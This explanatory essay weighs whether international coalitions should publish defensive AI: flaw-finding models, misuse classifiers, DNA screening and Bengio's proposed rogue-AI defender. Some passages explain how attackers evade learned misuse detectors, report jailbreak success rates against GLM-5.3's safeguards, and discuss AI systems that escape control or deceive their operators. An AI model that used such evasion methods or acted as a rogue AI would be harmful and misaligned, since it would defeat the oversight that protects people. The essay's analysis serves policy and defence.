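# International Coalitions for Defensive AI, and Whether Their Work Should Be Open

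## What is defensive AI, and what would it mean to make it open?

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence that people build or use mainly to prevent, detect or repair harm, including harm that others do with AI and harm that AI systems cause by themselves. The term covers both working products, such as programs that search software for security flaws, and systems that nobody has built yet. Many of the threats cross borders, so some researchers want countries to develop the defences in a coalition, which is a group of states, companies or laboratories that pursue a defensive aim together. Such a coalition would have to decide early how much of its work to publish.

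### Kinds of defensive AI

Some defensive tools find and repair software flaws, which are mistakes that let an attacker crash a program, steal from it or take it over. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, describes how well the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview could find them. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and worth attention. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old mistake,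 since patched, that let an attacker crash a machine from across the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Other defensive systems monitor how people use AI models. A company that runs a chatbot may want to know when a user asks the chatbot for help with a fraud or a weapon. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models for this. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company using the model supplies its own written policy, and the model classifies text against it. A bank and a games forum could therefore run the same model with different rules.

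A third kind of defence screens orders for synthetic DNA, which commercial laboratories make to order. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pointed out that a customer could design a genetic sequence, send it off and have the product shipped within five days. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins before making anything, and hold back suspicious orders. A model trained on biological sequences could in principle also catch an unfamiliar sequence that would act like a dangerous one. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists DNA screening among the measures that could help societies withstand biological risks from AI. It also found little concrete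 evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm.

These tools all work under human direction. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a much more ambitious defence, an AI smarter than humans that would protect against "rogue AIs". He means powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether a person gave them those goals or they escaped control. Such a system might, for example, attack with millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way no human team could manage. Bengio argues that existing security assumes human attackers, so defending against an enemy smarter than humans would require help that is also smarter than humans. He offers this as a Plan B, because some countries will regulate AI weakly and some groups will ignore the rules. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how to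 build such an AI with a guarantee that it is safe, and that a defender that escaped control would itself be a rogue AI. Arguments about publishing such a system do not necessarily apply to a DNA screener.

### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if people can use it both for protection and for attack. The flaw-finding tool is a clear example, because maintainers can use its report to repair a program and attackers can use the same report to break in. Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with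 Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

Whether using the tool counts as defence therefore depends on who has it and what they do with the results. Anthropic tried to control both. It first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. This is a form of vetted access, in which a provider gives a system only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic also followed coordinated disclosure, which meant telling the people who could fix a flaw before telling the public, and set itself a limit of 90 plus 45 days for publishing the details. The order matters because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when the report came out.

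The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology or piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and it can shift over time. Carlini and colleagues cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they later became a standard part of defence. The researchers expect AI to follow the same course eventually, though attackers may be ahead in the short run. This forecast comes from the model's own developer, and one precedent is weak evidence for it.

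Two more terms help in judging individual cases. Counterfactual possession is the chance that someone would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. For example, a spy agency that already knew about the OpenBSD flaw would learn nothing from an announcement. Transferability is how easily knowledge of a defence can be turned into a better attack. An attacker gains little from knowing that a supplier screens DNA orders, but could gain a lot from the list of sequences it checks for.

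### A ladder of openness

Openness means letting outsiders obtain and use a technology's methods, code, data or model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, according to how outsiders reach a model. Releases also differ in what the developer hands over. The table below orders the possible releases by how close they generally bring an outsider to a working defence.

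| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Judge how well the system performs and compare it with others | An account of how it works |
| Description of the method | Understand and criticise the approach, or try to rebuild it | Working software, and often the details needed to match the results |
| Code | Inspect and change the software, and reuse it in other projects | The trained model, and the data to train one |
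| Training data | Look for gaps and errors in what the model learned from; with the code, train a similar model | The computing power for training |
| Model weights | Run the model privately, adapt it, or strip out its safeguards | Often the training data and code, and a convenient way to use the model |
| Ready-to-use tool | Put the defence to work without building anything | Little beyond a computer able to run it |

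By far the largest step on the ladder is the one to releasing the weights, because training a model costs much more than running it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) estimates that the largest version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Someone who has the code and data but not the weights must pay for training, which someone with the weights can skip. Lacking the code for running the model hardly matters, because it is easy to write. Training costs have since grown, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

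For this reason, much of the debate is about weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. A developer can do neither with weights that people have already downloaded, and it cannot recall them.

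OpenAI's safeguard models are near the most open end of the range. Anyone may download the weights, modify them and use them under a permissive licence, and there is a guide to writing the policy. This openness left OpenAI with less control over how the models are used. It had not meant them to serve as chatbots, but it tested them as chatbots because it could not stop people from using them that way. Anthropic was much less open with Mythos Preview. It published test results and a fairly full description of the method but kept the model from general use. An outsider could repeat the procedure, which amounts to a sealed environment and a short request, with another model, but the results would depend on how good that model was.

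Developers can also skip rungs, and usually do. Meta has released weights for its Llama models without the training code, and under a licence that restricts their use, which is why Bengio and colleagues call such models open-weight and not open-source. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, puts the rungs in a different order. Its lowest class requires the weights, a technical report and test results. The middle class adds the code, and only the highest class requires the training data. The order differs because the framework ranks releases by how completely outsiders can study and reproduce a model, while the ladder above ranks them by how soon outsiders can use it. Training data help a lot with study and reproduction, but they do little to speed up use unless outsiders have a great deal of computing power.

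### Openness and transparency

Transparency means letting outsiders check what a technology or an organisation does, whether or not they may use the technology. Transparency and openness can each exist without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. They overlap at the bottom of the ladder, where test results are mainly useful for checking.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 points of disclosure, including where a company got its training data, which outside parties tested the model for risks before release, and whether the company reports security incidents. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all let people download the weights of their leading models, averaged 30 out of 100. Their models are open in the sense that anyone can run them, but outsiders know little about what went into them or how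 people use them. A company can also be relatively transparent without being an open-model developer. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was one of the three top scorers, who averaged 78, though the index does not count it as a developer of open models.

The index is an imperfect test of the distinction because a few of its points reward openness itself, including one for releasing weights. Since those points favor companies that release weights, the low scores of the three weight-releasing companies are stronger evidence for the distinction. But the two qualities don't conflict. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81, and open developers as a group scored higher than closed ones.

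The index covers general-purpose AI companies, but the distinction applies to defensive work too. Carlini and colleagues could not describe most of the flaws they had found without helping attackers, and admitted this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of various unpublished documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It is impractical to recover the file from the hash, but once the file is published, anyone can confirm that the two match. Readers will eventually be able to check that Anthropic held a given finding in April 2026, but until then they have to take the content on trust.

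### Coordination and collaboration

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides "cooperation" between countries into "coordination" and "collaboration". In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on a common goal and pursue it independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they do the work jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government organisations (called AI security institutes in some countries) that test advanced AI models. The paper notes that scholars do not agree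 on how to use these words, so the terms may mean something else in a treaty or a press release.

Governments usually have to share more when they build something together than when they each make the same commitment. Two governments that each promise to screen DNA orders can keep their software private and exchange only results. If they build one screening system together, their engineers will probably need the same code and perhaps the same list of dangerous sequences. A coalition may therefore be quite open among its members but closed to everyone else.

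### Two proposals from 2023

Two proposals from 2023 already disagreed about secrecy. In September, Bengio called for a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies to develop defences against rogue AI. He wanted several laboratories so that the error or capture of any one laboratory, company or state would not defeat the whole defence. They would share progress among themselves but keep their defensive methods confidential, so that attackers could not design around them. Bengio would still release safe by-products, in medicine for instance, and probably share some safety methods with all countries. In an essay later that year, Buterin also sought to strengthen defence against attack and keep power from concentrating, but through open and decentralised technology that people could use without trusting a central authority. He doubted that the public would trust any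 single body, even a multinational one, with a monopoly on highly advanced AI. Bengio wanted secrecy for research on AI systems meant to outthink a rogue one, whereas Buterin wrote mostly about technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure computers. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin presented such defences as protection against an AI takeover too.

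## Why would a coalition keep its defensive AI secret?

Bengio wants laboratories to keep much of their work on defences out of the usual academic channels, because criminals, other hostile people and a rogue AI with access to everything on the internet would read it. If a laboratory published its method for detecting coordinated computer viruses, for example, any of them could design viruses that the method misses.

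Bengio adds that people building a defender that can outthink a rogue AI may well discover ways to make AI more capable in general, which an attacker could also use. He expects whoever builds a rogue AI to start from the latest published research, so defenders can stay ahead only by keeping their best results unpublished.

Sharing results among the laboratories would speed up their research. It would also mean that if one laboratory's system went rogue, the others would have systems at least as capable to counter it. Bengio compares this to military research, except that the conflict is between humanity and rogue AIs.

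Preventing evasion and preventing the spread of capabilities require keeping different things secret. A list of the DNA sequences that a screening system checks would help someone evade the system, while a more efficient training method would help someone build a stronger AI, and neither would help with the other. The easiest premise to doubt is that attackers build on published work. It is plausible for criminal groups, which do not run large AI laboratories, but much less so for a hostile state with its own researchers, or for a system that escapes from a leading company and was built using that company's unpublished results. Secrecy stops such attackers from studying the defence, but it does not make the defender more capable than they are.

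Bengio would make exceptions for safe by-products and for some safety methods, which even undemocratic countries would probably receive. These exceptions are consistent with the rest of his argument. A method that keeps an AI from going rogue is most useful to people who might otherwise build an unsafe one, while a method for catching a rogue AI works best if that AI has never seen it. The exception gives little guidance on research that would serve both purposes, such as a test for whether a model is deceiving its operators.

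### What Bengio and LawZero publish now

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on safe-by-design AI and publishes research. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced his team's July 2026 release of a mathematical framework for "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), another of Bengio's publications, lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safe and calls for openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

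A laboratory that followed the 2023 rules could have published both. They concern how to build or test AI safely, which falls under the exception for safety methods, and neither is a plan for fighting a rogue AI. So his practice does not contradict the 2023 essay, though it looks more open than the essay might suggest.

His more recent public complaints are about who controls access. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three catastrophic risks, alongside chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AIs. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders it had chosen, he objected in an interview with Fortune (2026) that private individuals were deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure, and asked about the companies and countries that had been left out. Anthropic could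 meet that objection without publishing anything, either by giving more governments access or by letting a public body choose the recipients.

### The case against releasing untested weights

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay whose four authors include the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, calls for a coalition of governments to prepare for the worst that hostile people could do with advanced AI. It proposes a presumption against releasing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) until someone independent of the developer has evaluated its risks, which is a narrower rule than permanent secrecy.

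The rule covers all frontier models, but the essay also shows why defensive ones are a hard case. Vaccine designers often have to work with the dangerous pathogen, and sometimes make it, so they work in high-security laboratories. Zelikow and colleagues expect work on AI countermeasures to be similar. It may also require training models on classified intelligence or police data. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so releasing such a model could reveal secrets unrelated to how the defence works.

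They give several reasons for the presumption. The three most important are that nobody can undo a release, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot watch for misuse. Readers can check each of these against the International AI Safety Report of 2026.

Bengio and colleagues agree that there is no way to withdraw every copy of a released model. They add that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual wrongdoers but not determined ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai, a Chinese company that favours open release, also acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used its GLM-5.3 model once the weights were public.

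The claim about safeguards also largely holds up. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can protect a model against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. OpenAI has said that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after adversarial retraining. A developer can therefore release some models without handing over much that is dangerous. This helps least with dual-use defences, because a model that had learned nothing about breaking into software would be poor at finding the flaws that let people break in.

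The safeguards on a released model can be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They published the paper with Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to accept because anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

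Bengio and colleagues agree that monitoring is harder with open-weight models. Zelikow and colleagues point out that defenders then lose information as well as control. Companies that host their own models or platforms can see what attackers try and publish reports on it, as Google's Threat Analysis Group does, but nobody gets this information when attackers run a model on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends developing tools that could trace harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone will not be enough after a release.

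The safety report complicates the Hoover rule in one respect. Bengio and colleagues discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. By that measure, releasing a model no better than one people can already download does little harm. But several releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Both works also warn that thieves may steal a developer's model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A coalition that guarded its secret models badly would have the drawbacks of secrecy without the protection.

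All of these are reasons to withhold weights, but they give little reason to withhold test results or a description of a method. Bengio's worry about evasion does apply to descriptions, but there is an old objection to it from cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy got hold of it. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak because many people have to know them and machines fall into enemy hands, and a leaked design is much slower and more expensive to replace than a key.

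Modern ciphers meet this standard. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, has a fully public design. Its shortest keys have 128 binary digits, which gives 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys every second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. Knowing the design does not usefully shorten the search, because the message is protected entirely by uncertainty about the key.

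A learned misuse detector usually has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. It is a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests, which scores each new request and blocks those that score too high. It correctly classifies most requests that resemble its examples but gets some others wrong, and an attacker needs only those errors. Someone with a copy of the detector can search for them in private, with unlimited tries, and then use what works against the real system. Attackers who could study published safeguards have often defeated them.

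A defender could use a public model and keep one part of the system secret, like the key to a cipher. A company that runs one of OpenAI's public safeguard models, for example, could keep its own policy secret. But a cipher key is random, whereas an attacker can guess most of a fraud policy because all such policies forbid roughly the same things. Retraining the detector in secret doesn't solve the problem either, since detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

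The principle therefore does not refute Bengio, at least where detectors are concerned. Attackers can still probe a secret detector by sending it requests, but only where the operator can see them, block their accounts and correct the errors they find. This advantage lasts only while the detector stays secret. Even with it, attackers still get past the safeguards on current models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues. The principle does suggest that a coalition would be unwise to build a defence that stops working once its design leaks.

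Some defensive AI easily passes Kerckhoffs's test. Once users have installed a repair for a flaw that a model found, obtaining the model does not help an attacker exploit that flaw, because the repair does not rely on a detector that the attacker could fool. For defences of this kind, secrecy matters mainly before the repairs are installed, and its value depends on how much time it gives defenders.

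### How long a secret lasts

Zelikow and colleagues claim only that restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities. They expect governments and international criminal networks to obtain some of the capabilities they want regardless of the rules. One way to estimate the delay is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Lee and Barry (2026) made that comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They used an index that combines cybersecurity test results into one score. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and by October the best closed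 models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the leading open-weight model matched closed models released four months earlier. In that network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The networks had no active defenders, so the results show little about how the models would fare against a well-guarded company. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, measured hacking ability by how long the tasks take human experts. Epoch AI's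 *Open-weight models* gives an average lag since January 2026 for overall ability rather than hacking specifically.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, for models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, for two leading models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months |
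| Lee and Barry | Hacking, by combined score, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | All-round ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, though AISI's own comparison found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 estimates are all around half a year. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks AI could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If both its figures are right, open-weight models are one doubling behind and can handle tasks about half as long.

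The half-year estimate applies only to the exclusive use of a more capable model. A method could stay secret for longer if nobody else thought of it, or stop being secret in a day if someone leaked it. AISI also warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how long a coalition could keep a lead in, say, biological defence.

### What defenders could do in half a year

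Defenders with a head start can find and fix many flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in total before comparable open-weight models arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

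Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. The blogger jyn's *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is getting the fixes onto machines. A six-month lead is enough for browsers, which can update within days, but not for power grids. Grids and hospitals often run old software that their operators cannot easily take offline, and BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* cites Anthropic's own view that securing critical infrastructure may take years.

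Firefox is open source, and its developers publish repairs in the source code before the updated version reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to find the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. This is the clearest evidence here for Bengio's premise that a published defence helps attackers. In this case, though, developers would have to hide a repair only until they could ship it, which might be a matter of days or weeks.

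People disagree about whether the head start of 2026 prevented much harm. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still stressed that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, because a criminal also has to lure victims to it.

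The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about five months, and some of the flaws attackers would have found with a leaked copy in April were gone.

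## Why would a coalition publish its defensive AI?

A coalition that publishes a defence gives up any head start that secrecy would have given it. Advocates of publication argue that, in return, outsiders find its mistakes, the defence reaches people who could never buy it, users stop depending on a supplier, and nobody has to trust whoever is in charge. These four arguments support publishing different things. For instance, outsiders can look for mistakes in a published design without having any model's weights.

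### Outsiders find mistakes

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or software comes from its claimed sender. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. In 2022 the American standards agency NIST called for proposals for such schemes, which it publishes so that anyone can attack them. Liu (2025) repeated the invitation for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, and also encouraged people to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs.

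In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the signature schemes that advanced. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

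The weakness cut the effective key size in half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and the designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was efficiency, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a secure version would no longer have been competitive. Anthropic told the designers in June and the public on 28 July. According to the newsletter of Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. HAWK had not been deployed, so no systems needed replacing.

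This is a success for public review, because the weakness was found before anyone relied on HAWK. The model had started by reading the published research. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Public review can also correct reviewers' mistakes. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a separate paper on HAWK in June, then acknowledged a mistake in it and thanked the designers for their response.

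Still, human reviewers had missed the weakness in two years of public review. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the model mostly applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It adds that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind this kind of cryptography to rule out further attacks. Public review only helps if enough skilled people or machines take part.

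The case is much weaker evidence for publishing AI models. NIST had published a design, while the model that found the weakness was closed. Withdrawing a candidate is also far easier than replacing cryptography that people already use. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in December that American security agencies and a group of large technology companies were urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Even if this is true, a coalition could still publish its designs before anyone depends on them and keep its best flaw-finding model closed while people replace the old systems.

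One reason to publish even the design is that useful reviewers may be people a coalition would not think to ask. If an AI can examine a design for $100,000, a coalition could pay for private examinations instead, but it would still have to choose the reviewers, and a researcher from outside the field would have been an unlikely choice for a panel on HAWK. The earlier attacks that came close existed only because outsiders could study the scheme. Publication also lets everyone else check the verdict instead of having to trust it. Anyone could run Anthropic's code against HAWK and see that it worked.

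Cheap AI review weakens the argument for publication and will probably weaken it further. Private review may already be the better choice for a misuse detector, which attackers can evade once they have a copy.

### The defence reaches more people

Vetted access reaches only approved organisations. In late June 2026 the US government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos family, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A small country's health ministry could not have been on that list, and a volunteer who maintains software used by thousands of companies probably wasn't either.

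Volunteer maintainers can use a published tool without anyone's approval. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that strict release rules and heavy guardrails affect the ability of startups, companies outside AI and independent researchers to build things for defenders. The programmer Simon Willison points out that whatever anyone spends on securing an open-source library benefits all its users, so giving one maintainer a good tool can protect people who have never heard of it.

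A model with free weights still costs money to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary hospital server has. A hospital would have to rent machines or pay a company to host the model, though it could choose among hosts.

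Smaller models may be enough for some work. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But users need some skill to adapt a model safely. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Organisations without security staff are the least likely to notice it.

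A more serious problem is that a release also reaches attackers, and a criminal group may start using a new tool sooner than a hospital can. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap by giving defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers can already get. This is a good argument for releasing abilities that attackers have or will soon get anyway, but it does not justify releasing one that they would otherwise have lacked for years.

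Buterin has suggested another option, which is to leave the dangerous skills out of the model and let everyone use it. In October 2026 he backed Moonshot's decision to omit advanced attack skills from the training data of Kimi 3.1. iProUP reports that he considers it much less harmful to restrict what a model can do than to restrict who may use it, because restricting users could create classes of citizens whose access depends on their nationality and credentials.

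Moonshot also cut back the attack skills of Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% on a test of offensive ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. Some of that gap is probably because open models generally lag behind closed ones. Cutting back attack skills also works better for a model that classifies scam messages, which loses little if it can't break into computers, than for dual-use tools such as those that find software flaws.

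### Users do not depend on a supplier

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had released for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could do what the government's evidence showed.

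The government revoked the order on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jones's *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (2026) reported that the European Commission had by then called the incident another example of why Europe needed technological autonomy.

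A European hospital that used these models to check its software would have lost them overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. It could have continued with an open-weight model if it had also kept one on its own machines. A supplier's rules can also block a defender's work while the service is running. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reports that Hugging Face turned to an open model during an intrusion because closed tools had blocked its analysis.

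This independence has limits. It covers only the version the user has already downloaded, and the developer may not publish the next one. CFG notes doubts about whether the Chinese government will keep tolerating Chinese companies' open releases. Users who run a model locally also need chips and electricity, and they usually get a weaker model, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year. For many defenders, it would make sense to use a closed model day to day and keep an open one in reserve.

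The argument from independence also supports owning a copy more than publishing one. A coalition could give each member government the weights without releasing them to the public. Members would then be safe from a sudden cut-off, though each extra copy would be another that thieves could steal. Countries outside the coalition would be as dependent as before, so how far independence justifies publication depends on whether the coalition means to protect them too.

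### Nobody has to trust the centre

Buterin calls his strategy "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential defensive acceleration" means speeding up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help to harm them. "Decentralised and democratic" means that this protection should not give more power to a central authority.

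Buterin contrasts decentralised defence with centralised defence, which tries to find dangerous people and stop them. As an extreme example of the centralised kind, *d/acc* uses a hypothetical scenario in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to interpret. Decentralised defence reduces the damage attacks do, whoever launches them. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which buildings filter their air, people carry testers that beep when they detect the virus, and ordinary medical facilities make a vaccine from open-source instructions.

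Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, roughly estimates how much such measures could reduce the transmission of disease. Better air might reduce it by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These estimates are guesses and depend on most people adopting the measures, but none of the measures requires monitoring the whole population.

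Buterin distrusts centralised defence because the centre is often the source of risk. He gives two examples from Covid: research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Nobody has established the first claim, so it is weak evidence. The second is a better example, because many countries take advice from the same body and can all repeat its mistake. He thinks a military is the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their militaries from their safety rules.

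A coalition that secretly held the strongest defensive AI would be a centre of this kind. Everyone else would be safe only while it stayed competent and well-intentioned. The same worry applies to a company. Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the makers of a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws should not be the only ones to decide how to govern it. Public oversight could meet this objection, and Bengio's similar complaint about Anthropic, without publication.

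The best-known reply to Buterin's 2025 essay came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario about superhuman AI that Buterin was criticising. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers where both are possible, but argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. He would decide case by case, and he thinks the best strategy with superintelligent AI is to make sure that the most powerful systems are well-behaved. Ramez Naam, a technologist who favours spreading AI widely, similarly concedes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed a model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

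### What if AI advances too fast?

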